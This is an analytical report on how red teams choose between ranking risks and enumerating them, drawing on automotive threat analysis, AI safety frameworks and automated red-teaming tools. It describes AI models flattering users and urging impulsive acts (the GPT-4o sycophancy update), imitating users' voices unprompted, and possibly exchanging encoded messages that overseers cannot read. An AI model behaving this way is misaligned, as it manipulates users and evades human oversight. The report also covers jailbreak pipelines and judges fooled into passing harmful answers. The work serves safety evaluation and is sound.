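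Severity is also hard to rank, and two careful developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have ended up with different lists of catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund report that in February 2026 Anthropic added sabotage by AI models to its list and removed radiological and nuclear weapons, along with references to cyber operations, which had never been a formal category. Anthropic gave no reason for the removals, and Williams and Freund suggest that it may now consider a catastrophe from these sources unlikely. OpenAI still tracks cyber capabilities, and the weapons study by Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain. However, that study tested a different developer's model, and a radiological attack would probably kill far fewer people than an epidemic, so Anthropic may be right.

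Severity also cannot help a team choose between paths to the same harm. When a red team examines attacks on hospitals, every path on its list ends with computers that stop working, so it has to use feasibility to decide where to start. It is safer to postpone low-feasibility tests than to cancel them, and to drop a path only when an easier path causes the same damage and cannot be removed.

Severity rankings may seem more reliable than feasibility rankings partly because they are harder to test. Researchers can run a trial and find that a feasibility estimate was badly wrong, but they can't stage an epidemic to check an impact rating. Analysts who agree that one outcome is worse than another may all be wrong, and their ranking would still look stable for years.

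Researchers could test this by having independent teams rate the same harms and attack paths, then measuring agreement on severity and feasibility separately. Breier and Hou have not measured how consistently their own method is applied by analysts, and name this as future work. For feasibility, forecasters should also predict the order of success rates across dozens of tasks before uplift studies begin. Forecasters who overestimate every success rate might still know which tasks are easiest, which a trial of one workflow can't show. For severity, developers could compare their ratings with the damage from real incidents, although small incidents may be a poor guide to catastrophes.

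Developers would also need to test some of the paths that their ranking rejected, because otherwise they cannot estimate r. In the search model, the 800 discarded paths contain ten serious ones. A team that examined 100 of them at random would have about a 26% chance of finding none and wrongly concluding that the ranking was sound. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, it would need to examine just over 200, which would take more than its budget of 200 hours. Few red teams could do that alone, but several developers could divide the work and share the results.

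## What a risk-first plan misses, and how open-ended testing compensates

Testing a sample of rejected paths can show a team that it ranked a harm too low, but not that it left a harm off the list entirely. Critics see such omissions as the main weakness of risk-first analysis. But a checklist or taxonomy also covers only what its writers thought of. For each missed harm, it therefore matters whether a longer list would have included it or only testers exploring freely could have found it.

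### Two surprises in GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update that caused GPT-4o to flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

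The safety tests that could block a release at OpenAI dealt mostly with malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers thought the new model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial seemed to like it. The company later called the release the wrong decision.

Exhaustive enumeration would probably have caught this problem. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. A team that wrote a release test for every rule in the Model Spec would have tested for sycophancy. STRIDE or a list of misuses would not have led to that test, because nobody was attacking or misusing the model. Unstructured exploration partly worked. Testers noticed that something had changed but did not identify it as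 sycophancy.

Checking each change in the update separately would not have been enough. The changes, which included a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The other surprise was GPT-4o's imitation of users' voices, which testers found through exploration in 2024. Fraud with cloned voices was already a familiar threat, but GPT-4o imitated users without being asked. Analysts could have put "wrong speaker" on a list of possible failures by asking how each property of the model's speech, such as words, accent and speaker, might go wrong. But they would have needed a checklist designed for a new kind of product, and a few test conversations might still have missed a failure that happened only occasionally.

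Open-ended testing can also find abilities that look harmless on a list. Ahmad and colleagues report that red teamers discovered GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as base64. OpenAI then tested whether one model could encrypt or compress a message so that another could recover it, which might let models exchange messages their overseers can't read.

### Harms on someone else's list

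Some omissions from safety frameworks are easier to fix because another company has already listed the harm. Meta's first framework, from February 2025, covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. In April 2026, Meta added loss of control. It also named nuclear and radiological risks and "physical autonomy" as emerging risks, which it will investigate but can't yet measure rigorously.

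Most of these additions were already on other companies' lists. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Naver and xAI covered loss of control by name, and six companies covered nuclear and radiological weapons. Meta may have known about these risks and left them out deliberately. It still considers a lack of nuclear materials, rather than of expert information, the main limit on a would-be attacker.

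Physical autonomy includes AI that directs swarms of drones or runs power grids and water treatment plants. None of the lists in METR's comparison includes it. However, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU code of practice released in July 2025, lists the ability to control physical systems as a possible source of risk. A team using that chapter as a checklist would have found the idea nine months before Meta's update. As a simple first test, Meta suggests having a model fly a simulated drone from down the street to a particular piece of furniture inside a house. If the model fails, testers may be able to rule out the danger for now.

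Companies also leave out harms that others track. OpenAI's list, for example, omits harmful manipulation, which Google DeepMind's includes. Companies rarely explain such choices. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for giving reasons. Cohere, however, says it excludes nuclear, radiological and autonomy risks because it considers the research on them too immature. A company that followed this reasoning would be most likely to leave out the harms that researchers understand least.

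### Cryptographic weaknesses in 2026

AI models found weaknesses in cryptography in 2026. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks.

The cyber scenarios Meta published in April do not mention such weaknesses. They cover break-ins, the discovery and exploitation of unknown flaws in popular software, and large-scale fraud. The scenario about software flaws comes closest, but Meta's example test is exploiting a critical vulnerability in a real code base. A program can implement an encryption method perfectly and still be insecure if the method itself is weak. The EU code's description of cyber offence doesn't name cryptography, but it includes automated vulnerability discovery, which is broad enough to cover it.

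OpenAI's framework has a broader category. METR quotes the framework's definition of critical capabilities, which includes new kinds of threat "with no ready precedent". OpenAI could use this definition to classify a cryptographic discovery after somebody had made it, but it would not help testers decide where to look.

An exhaustive list would probably have included broken cryptography, an old worry in computer security, but the ranking might then have removed it. In the truck example, engineers stopped the rest-stop attack by requiring signed software and recorded the assumption that the signing key stays secret. An attacker who broke the signature method would not need the key. Engineers who considered this might have assumed that it would take several experts more than six months. On the example scale in ISO/SAE 21434, that is 19 points for time and 8 for expertise, and those two scores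 alone are enough for a rating of very low feasibility. To notice that the rating was out of date, the engineers would have needed to know how good AI models had become at the relevant mathematics. Red teams could find this out by exploring a model's mathematical ability before anyone has connected it to a harm.

### How car makers look for unknown dangers

Car makers have a separate standard for dangers that arise when nothing has broken and nobody is attacking. ISO's *Road vehicles -- Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448) covers functions that are unsafe because their specification or performance is inadequate. Validas' vendor guide *What Is ISO 21448?* gives the example of a camera that has no fault but misreads the road because of sun glare or an unusual marking.

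The standard treats known and unknown hazardous scenarios separately. Engineers can test the known ones individually. For the unknown ones, which a draft of the standard calls Area 3, developers should document their validation results and their evaluation of the remaining risk (ISO, 2022). Another clause covers what to monitor once vehicles are on the road.

Engineers can test at random to look for situations that nobody has thought of. ISO 34502, a related standard for automated driving, has an annex on constrained random testing. A team might have a simulator randomly vary the speed of a car that cuts in, the gap it leaves and the angle of the sun, within realistic limits, and then examine whatever goes wrong.

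Random testing can also put an upper limit on the risk from unknown dangers without identifying any of them. If a vehicle drives three million kilometres without a dangerous failure, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate of such failures is below about one per million kilometres. This conclusion holds only if the test driving resembles real driving and engineers recognise a failure when they see one.

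Both conditions cause trouble for AI models. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate misuse, which are the main concern in most dangerous-capability testing. An attacker keeps trying until a request works, even if ordinary users would rarely make that request, so a low failure rate among ordinary users provides little reassurance. The standard is a better model for accidental problems such as GPT-4o's flattery. But OpenAI's trial did expose the update to ordinary users, and it still missed the problem because OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the answers. Flattery is harder to detect than a crash because users may give a flattering answer a thumbs-up.

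### What the EU code asks for

The EU code combines a fixed list with a search for other risks. Developers who follow it must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also compile their own list from broad types of risk, such as those to public health and to society as a whole, taking account of incidents and near misses. The code is voluntary, but developers who don't follow it must show that they comply with the EU's AI Act in another way. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), enforcement was due to begin in August 2026.

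The code requires developers to include open-ended testing in their evaluations "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". But the stated purpose is to improve understanding of "the systemic risk", meaning one the developer has already identified. Read literally, a developer that has identified cyberattacks as a risk has to look for surprises related to them, but does not have to explore the model without a particular risk in mind. METR's framework template, which draws on the code, is broader and calls for open-ended testing to discover unexpected behaviours and properties.

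It is unclear whether the code would have caught the GPT-4o problem. The European Commission gives public mental health as an example of what developers should consider when they compile their own list. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can flatter people too.

### Combining chosen areas with exploration

OpenAI's external red-teaming starts with priorities that testers can change. Ahmad and colleagues explain that OpenAI's staff usually choose the first areas because they know the early test results and which abilities to expect. For GPT-4, the staff prioritised areas such as natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour. For the image generator DALL-E 3, misinformation and bias were higher priorities. Outside experts then help shape the questions for each area and can also broaden the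 areas.

Testers' findings can then become part of the checklist. Open-ended testing of DALL-E 3 revealed gaps in its defences against misleading images, sexual content and depictions of self-harm. OpenAI had GPT-4 generate more prompts like the testers' and built automated tests from the results. If a finding doesn't fit any existing policy, OpenAI has to decide whether to write a new one or change how the model should behave.

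This is a good reply to the charge that risk-first teams never find risks they did not list. However, the initial ranking still affects the exploration, because OpenAI selects testers partly by the areas it has chosen. A group of biologists and hackers may explore freely and still miss that a model encourages lonely people to depend on it. OpenAI could reduce this problem by reserving some places for people whose expertise is outside those areas.

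### What companies promise to look for

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 paper by researchers at SaferAI, scores how well the twelve companies' frameworks identify risks. The median overall score for risk identification is 16%. OpenAI has the highest score, 32%, and Cohere, Naver and Microsoft have the lowest, 7%. A company that adopted the best practice from the twelve frameworks on every point would score 47%.

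The companies score worst on finding unknown risks. Each gets between 0% and 10%, where 10% means that its framework barely acknowledges the issue. Amazon and G42 indicate that red-teaming may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA mentions that it may test for "emerging risks", but no company commits to a process for finding them or to updating its risk models with what red teams discover.

The companies score higher on risk modelling, which means working out how a risk could lead to harm. Meta gets 41% and xAI 31%, and the others range from 4% to 29%. Meta published concrete threat scenarios, and xAI described five steps in designing a biological or chemical weapon with AI. Although Meta scored highest, its framework at the time covered only two areas of risk, one of the shortest lists among the companies.

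These scores reflect written commitments, and actual practice may be better. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in 2022 but received no credit because its framework did not mention the practice. Ahmad and colleagues likewise describe exploration that OpenAI's framework does not commit the company to. Written commitments still matter because a company can quietly drop a practice it never committed to, especially when a release is late.

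### How much time to reserve

The EU code requires developers to provide appropriate staff, money and computing power, but does not specify how much should go to open-ended testing. A simple model with illustrative numbers shows what that amount depends on.

Suppose a system has 20 serious failures in the areas a team has listed and five elsewhere. Structured testing finds half of the remaining listed failures every 40 hours. Open-ended testing is slower and finds half of the remaining unlisted failures every 80 hours. With 200 hours in total, the team can expect these results:

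| Hours of open-ended testing | Listed failures found | Unlisted failures found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.4 | 0 | 19.4 |
| 20 | 19.1 | 0.8 | 19.9 |
| 50 | 18.5 | 1.8 | 20.3 |
| 100 | 16.5 | 2.9 | 19.4 |

The team does best by spending about 53 hours, or roughly a quarter of the total, on open-ended testing. The first 20 hours are especially worthwhile because the team finds 0.8 more unlisted failures and only about 0.25 fewer listed failures.

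The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If an unlisted failure does five times as much damage as a listed one, the team should spend about 115 hours exploring, more than half its time. If all failures are equally bad and the team has less than 120 hours, it should not explore at all, because listed failures are still so easy to find. A team on a short project could justify skipping exploration only if it were confident that an unlisted failure would be no worse than a listed one, and that confidence is hard to defend with dangerous capabilities.

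Teams can estimate from their own results whether further exploration is worthwhile. A method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good does this by counting the kinds of finding that have turned up only once. If testers report 40 findings, and ten of them are the only example of their kind, the chance that the next finding will be of a new kind is roughly 10/40, or 25%. If only one is, the chance is about 2.5%, and the team could move its remaining hours to structured tests. The estimate holds only for similar testers working on the same model. A new group might immediately find problems by trying things the first group would never have tried.

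To settle the question for the whole field, developers would need to record the hours they spent on each type of testing and the severity of what they found. After release, they could check whether each serious incident involved a harm on their own list, on someone else's list or on no list. Flattery was in OpenAI's Model Spec, and loss of control was in other companies' frameworks, so comparing lists may be an easy first step before more exploration. But a few known cases are weak evidence, because the harms that nobody has imagined may not have happened yet.

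### When to rank again

Under the EU code, developers must reassess their framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate. Reasons include a serious incident or near miss, a major change in how they develop models, and defences that have become less effective. Meta has a similar 12-month rule for its own framework. The code also requires developers to update their report on a model if its abilities, tendencies or tools change materially. For their most capable models, they must usually provide an update every six months.

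Scheduled reviews would not have helped with GPT-4o, because the problem appeared within days of an update. A rule requiring review after material changes might not have helped either, because OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle. A developer can't always tell whether a change is material until it has tested the result. OpenAI has since concluded that no launch is small. It promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good, and planned to let volunteers try some models early.

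Some triggers will appear only after release. Meta explains in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) that it monitors live traffic for unexpected problems because "no evaluation is exhaustive". Most frameworks promise little such monitoring, and nine of the twelve companies in SaferAI's assessment scored 10% or less for monitoring new risks after release. Regulators could also watch for new risks, but the experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter warned that nobody at the EU's AI Office had the job of scanning developments at the frontier, and recommended setting up a foresight unit.

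A red team could add its own triggers for reviewing its ranking, such as a finding that fits no category, a harm newly added to another developer's list, or independent reports from two testers that a model seems wrong. The last trigger might have stopped the GPT-4o update, but it could also delay many good releases. Developers could test it on past updates by counting the problems it would have caught and the harmless updates it would have delayed. OpenAI's account covers only the update that went wrong, so it does not show how often testers had similar concerns about updates that turned out to be fine.

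## Whether automation makes exhaustive enumeration affordable

Analysts rank harms first because they don't have time to examine everything. Language models can now write attack paths in seconds, so teams may no longer need to limit how many they write. But somebody still has to check whether each generated path works.

### Attack trees for cars

*Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents DefenseWeaver, a system that uses GPT-4 to analyse individual vehicle components. An engineer describes each component and its connections, including software versions and debugging ports, and supplies a threat scenario with a starting point and a target, such as an attacker who starts at the infotainment unit and tries to disable the door controller. An ordinary search algorithm lists every route between the two that does not pass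 through the same component twice. DefenseWeaver then splits the routes into pieces, each with one component and its connections, because irrelevant details can distract a language model.

Three language-model agents do the rest. The first proposes ways to attack each component and marks whether the attacker needs all of them or only one. The second joins these attacks into an attack tree and sends back any that do not fit together. The third scores each step on the five feasibility factors in ISO/SAE 21434.

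For each factor, an attack path gets the score of its hardest step, which can make long attacks look too easy. On the standard's example scale, an attack with six steps of a month each would get the 4 points for one month of elapsed time instead of the 17 points for six months.

Yang and colleagues tried DefenseWeaver on components from four real cars: two door controllers, a cockpit controller and a keyless entry system. Penetration testers confirmed 11 attack paths, which the manufacturers and suppliers then fixed. On two of the 11, the testers got only as far as connecting to a debugging port and could not read the software behind it. The tests show that DefenseWeaver can find real attacks, but not what share of its suggestions are real, because Yang and colleagues do not report how many paths the testers tried without success.

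Seven security experts also drew attack trees for these components, a drone and a ship's navigation system. They then rated DefenseWeaver's trees and one another's from 1 to 4:

| | DefenseWeaver | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Logical soundness | 3.62 | 3.43 |
| Lack of repetition | 3.67 | 3.70 |
| Unexpected attacks | 2.73 | 1.33 |
| Detail | 3.88 | 2.74 |
| Match with the actual system | 3.71 | 2.58 |
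| Minutes per tree | 0.43 | 36.12 |

Some experts treated the two door controllers too similarly and missed a debugging port that only one car's gateway had. However, the ratings measure how good an attack tree looks to an expert, not whether its attacks work. The score for unexpected attacks also favours longer lists, because it depends on how many such attacks a tree contains.

Companies including Xiaomi have used DefenseWeaver to generate more than 8,200 trees. Generating them at the experts' speed would have taken about 4,900 hours, compared with 59 for the software.

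People have to supply DefenseWeaver's threat scenarios, so it can be thorough only about threats that somebody has already thought of. Yang and colleagues suggest using STRIDE to generate the scenarios too. There is little evidence of how much DefenseWeaver misses. For the drone and the ship, it reproduced all four attacks that Yang and colleagues took from earlier research. But a tool that finds 47% of such attacks would find all four about 5% of the time, and that research may have been in GPT-4's training data.

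### Models list threats better than they rate them

Pi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *GARAGE*, tested which parts of an attack AI models can work out. They chose four published attacks on real cars, removed each one from the reference material and hid the car's make and model. Eight AI models each tried to reconstruct every attack ten times from the car's design, for 320 runs in total. Even the most expensive model cost less than ten cents a run.

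The models found an at least partly valid way into the car 95% of the time and the final effect on the vehicle 99% of the time. They succeeded only 15% of the time at the step where the attacker's code runs, because that step depends on details of one manufacturer's software. Pi and colleagues conclude that models can list threat scenarios and draft attack paths, but that experts still have to check feasibility.

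The overall scores may be too high. One of the eight models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, also judged the results, and it came first. The models did about as well without any reference material, so they may have memorized some of these well-known attacks. But the models date from 2025 and worked only from documents, so a current model that could examine a component's software might fill in many of the missing steps.

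Models have done worse at rating risks. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built a benchmark from 3,000 industrial analyses of one accidental failure, in which a car accelerates when it should not. Engineers rate such safety problems similarly to attacks. The nine models tested identified almost everyone at risk, but the best chose the correct overall risk class only 53% of the time. Two engineers who reviewed the original analyses agreed about 90% of the time.

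The models made some dangerous errors, putting 15% of the cases that needed special safety measures into the class that needs none. The share rose to 41% when Wu and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning first.

Such errors matter because automated enumeration still ends with a ranking. In one DefenseWeaver analysis of a vehicle network, 37 of 101 threat scenarios had a risk value of 3 or more, the level at which Yang and colleagues consider penetration testing justified. A team that follows this rule relies on the automated ratings to rule out testing the other 64.

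### Automated red-teaming of AI models

Analysts can list an AI assistant's components, such as its email and calendar access. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) adapts the car standard's TARA to such assistants, listing threats and then scoring the impact and likelihood of each. It covers attacks on an assistant's users but not dangerous capabilities.

Developers automate the attack attempts when they test a model's behaviour. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one model writes test prompts, the target model answers them and a third model judges the answers. Microsoft's open-source tool PyRIT provides the components for this, including collections of prompts, ways of rewording them, multi-step strategies and automatic scoring. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their team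 used PyRIT to move from fully manual testing to testing supported by automation, and that it helped them cover more risks and find serious problems faster, but they do not measure the improvement.

Automation can produce enough prompts. S-Eval, one of the tools in the review, generated over 220,000 prompts from a list of 102 risks, or about 2,160 per risk. That is about seven times the 299 attempts needed, by Kaur's calculation, to rule out a 1% rate of harmful output.

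Many automatically generated prompts may test the same thing. JailBench, a Chinese-language benchmark, uses software to expand 540 harmful requests into 10,800 prompts. Twenty versions of each request help test whether a model refuses consistently, but they do not make the list of requests more complete.

Srivastava and colleagues conclude that automated testing consistently finds weaknesses that manual testing misses, especially in long conversations and in several languages, though their search excluded a major preprint server where much of this research first appears. They also describe defences that stopped nearly every attack in a fixed set of tests but failed more than 90% of the time against attackers who adapted to them. Passing a large set of fixed prompts can therefore give false reassurance.

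Newer tools adapt during testing. One agent in the review, ARMs, chooses among more than ten strategies for testing models that handle both images and text, and records a wide variety of failures. The automated system that Anthropic compared with its bug bounties also adapts, though that comparison covered only filters for biological weapons.

### The cost of checking

Even when a machine can make a million attempts, people still have to review the results. Suppose 100 of a million answers are harmful, and an automated judge flags 90% of these but also 1% of the harmless ones. People would have to review 10,089 answers to find 90 harmful ones, which would take about 841 hours at five minutes each.

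A judge's accuracy can also change with the style of the answers. The review cites work by Eiras and colleagues in which changes in style shifted the share of harmful answers a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. In extreme cases, deliberate manipulation made a judge classify every harmful answer as safe.

Automated judges are least reliable where mistakes could be most serious. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, such judges work well for simple tasks such as recognising hate speech, but only experts can accurately assess answers about medicine, cybersecurity or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most of the dangerous capabilities in developers' safety frameworks fall into these areas.

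The effort needed to check a finding varies widely. In Tuma and colleagues' car industry trial, teams took as little as five minutes to analyse a threat fully, including how the attack would work and whether it was feasible. At that pace, a team of three would need 250 person-hours to check 1,000 generated threats. By contrast, Hong and colleagues' trial with novices took eight weeks in a laboratory, and its result was still uncertain.

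Engineers can save some of this work by grouping car threats that depend on the same flaw and checking them together. This is harder with an AI model, because testers often can't tell whether two prompts exploit the same weakness.

Automation could save time on checking threats as well as listing them, if advice from a language model helps people judge them. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, point out that threat analysis has no agreed definition of when it is finished, and that having to validate threats slows it down. They planned an experiment on whether practitioners judge threats better with advice from a language model, a diagram of the system, or both.

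Someone also has to act on the confirmed threats. According to *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology*, existing TARA methods end with goals, requirements or design patterns, which developers must then turn into working network rules.

### Estimating how many threats remain

Even a very long list of threats may be incomplete, but a team can estimate how many are missing by comparing two independent searches. Biologists call this method capture-recapture and use it to count fish. At the second company in the car industry trial, the STRIDE team found six high-priority threats and the eSTRIDE team found 15, with four in common. The estimated total is 6 × 15 / 4 = 22.5. The teams found 17 different threats between them, so they missed about five or six. The formula assumes that the eSTRIDE team found the same share of all the threats as it did of the STRIDE team's six.

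A standard correction for small samples gives a total of (7 × 16 / 5) − 1 = 21.4, which leaves four or five threats unfound. Both figures are very uncertain. A rough 95% range for the total runs from the 17 known threats to about 29. The simple formula would have given 30 if the teams had shared three threats instead of four, and 18 if they had shared five.

The formula can underestimate the total number of threats when the searches are not independent, as happened at the first company. Its STRIDE team found four high-priority threats, and its eSTRIDE team found the same four plus four more. The formula gives 4 × 8 / 4 = 8, which implies that the two teams together found every high-priority threat. But Tuma and colleagues report that both teams began with the people and systems outside the diagram's boundary, where some of the serious threats were, and so found the same ones early on. This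 shared starting point increased the overlap, which lowered the estimate.

The estimate is also too low when some threats are much easier to find than others. Suppose each team has a 90% chance of finding each of 10 obvious threats and a 10% chance of finding each of 20 obscure ones. Each team would find 11 threats on average, with 8.3 found by both. The formula gives 11 × 11 / 8.3 ≈ 14.6, so the teams would think they had together missed about one threat when they had missed 16. The estimate is too high when an eSTRIDE team skips threats that a STRIDE team looks for, because this reduces the overlap.

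Comparing two runs of the same model is a weak way to check an automated enumeration for gaps, because both runs probably miss the same threats. It would be better to compare the model's list with one that people wrote without seeing it, though both may still miss obscure threats.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Developers also need to know how often a known kind of failure will occur once many more people use a model than tested it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this from tests that produced no failures. Because a model's answers vary, a query it refuses 999 times may get a harmful answer on the next attempt. They call the chance that a query gets a harmful answer its elicitation probability, and measure it by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to give one particular harmful answer.

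The queries with the highest probabilities account for much of the risk, and the highest probability tends to rise predictably as the number of queries grows. If it is 10⁻ᵏ, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies k by about the same factor. In this illustrative case, the factor is 0.75:

| Queries | k | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
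| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2% |

A team that tried each of 1,000 queries once would probably see no harmful answer. But if it measured how likely each query was to produce a harmful answer, it could predict that one of 100,000 similar queries would do so in about 2% of attempts.

To make a forecast, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

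The method was tested on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When 900 queries were used to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 queries, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low, which is the more dangerous error.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They extrapolated to at most 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, while widely used models handle billions a day. With only ten scores, chance can affect the line. The method also assumes that later queries resemble the test queries, but real attackers change their approach when something fails.

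The team also has to name the behaviour in advance, so it can't use the method to discover a new kind of harm. Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of a specific sentence or keyword, which is weak evidence that an answer would help someone.

### Where enumeration can replace ranking

Enumeration can replace an early ranking when a machine can generate the tests and reliably check the results. For example, software can check whether an assistant reveals a secret that testers planted, or whether a model retrieves a hidden code in a security exercise. In the earlier search-budget example, ranking took 40 hours and each of the 1,000 paths took an hour to examine. If a machine needed three minutes per path, it could examine all of them in 50 hours, and spending 40 hours on a ranking would never be worthwhile.

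Software can list every attack route through a car's documented network, so engineers have little reason to leave any off the list. They still have to choose which attacks to try on a real car.

Enumeration can't replace ranking when experts or long trials have to confirm the harm. A developer could have a model list 300 laboratory tasks in an afternoon but could not run an eight-week trial for each one. Someone still has to decide which harms the model should look for.

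Automation lets a team postpone some of its ranking until it has evidence. A developer could run inexpensive automated tests for every harm on its list, forecast how often each failure would occur in use, and have experts examine the most severe and most likely ones. This should work better than guessing beforehand, but if a test misses a dangerous ability, the experts will examine the wrong harms.

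Researchers could test how far automated enumeration can go by giving two teams the same total hours, including time spent checking. One team would generate threats automatically, and the other would rank harms first and search by hand. The researchers would then compare how many serious threats each team confirmed.

Developers of automated tools could help now by publishing what share of the tools' suggestions fail. If half of DefenseWeaver's suggested paths work, testers would need about 22 penetration tests to confirm 11 paths, which a manufacturer could afford. If only one in 50 works, they would need about 550 tests, and the manufacturer would have to rank the paths before testing any.
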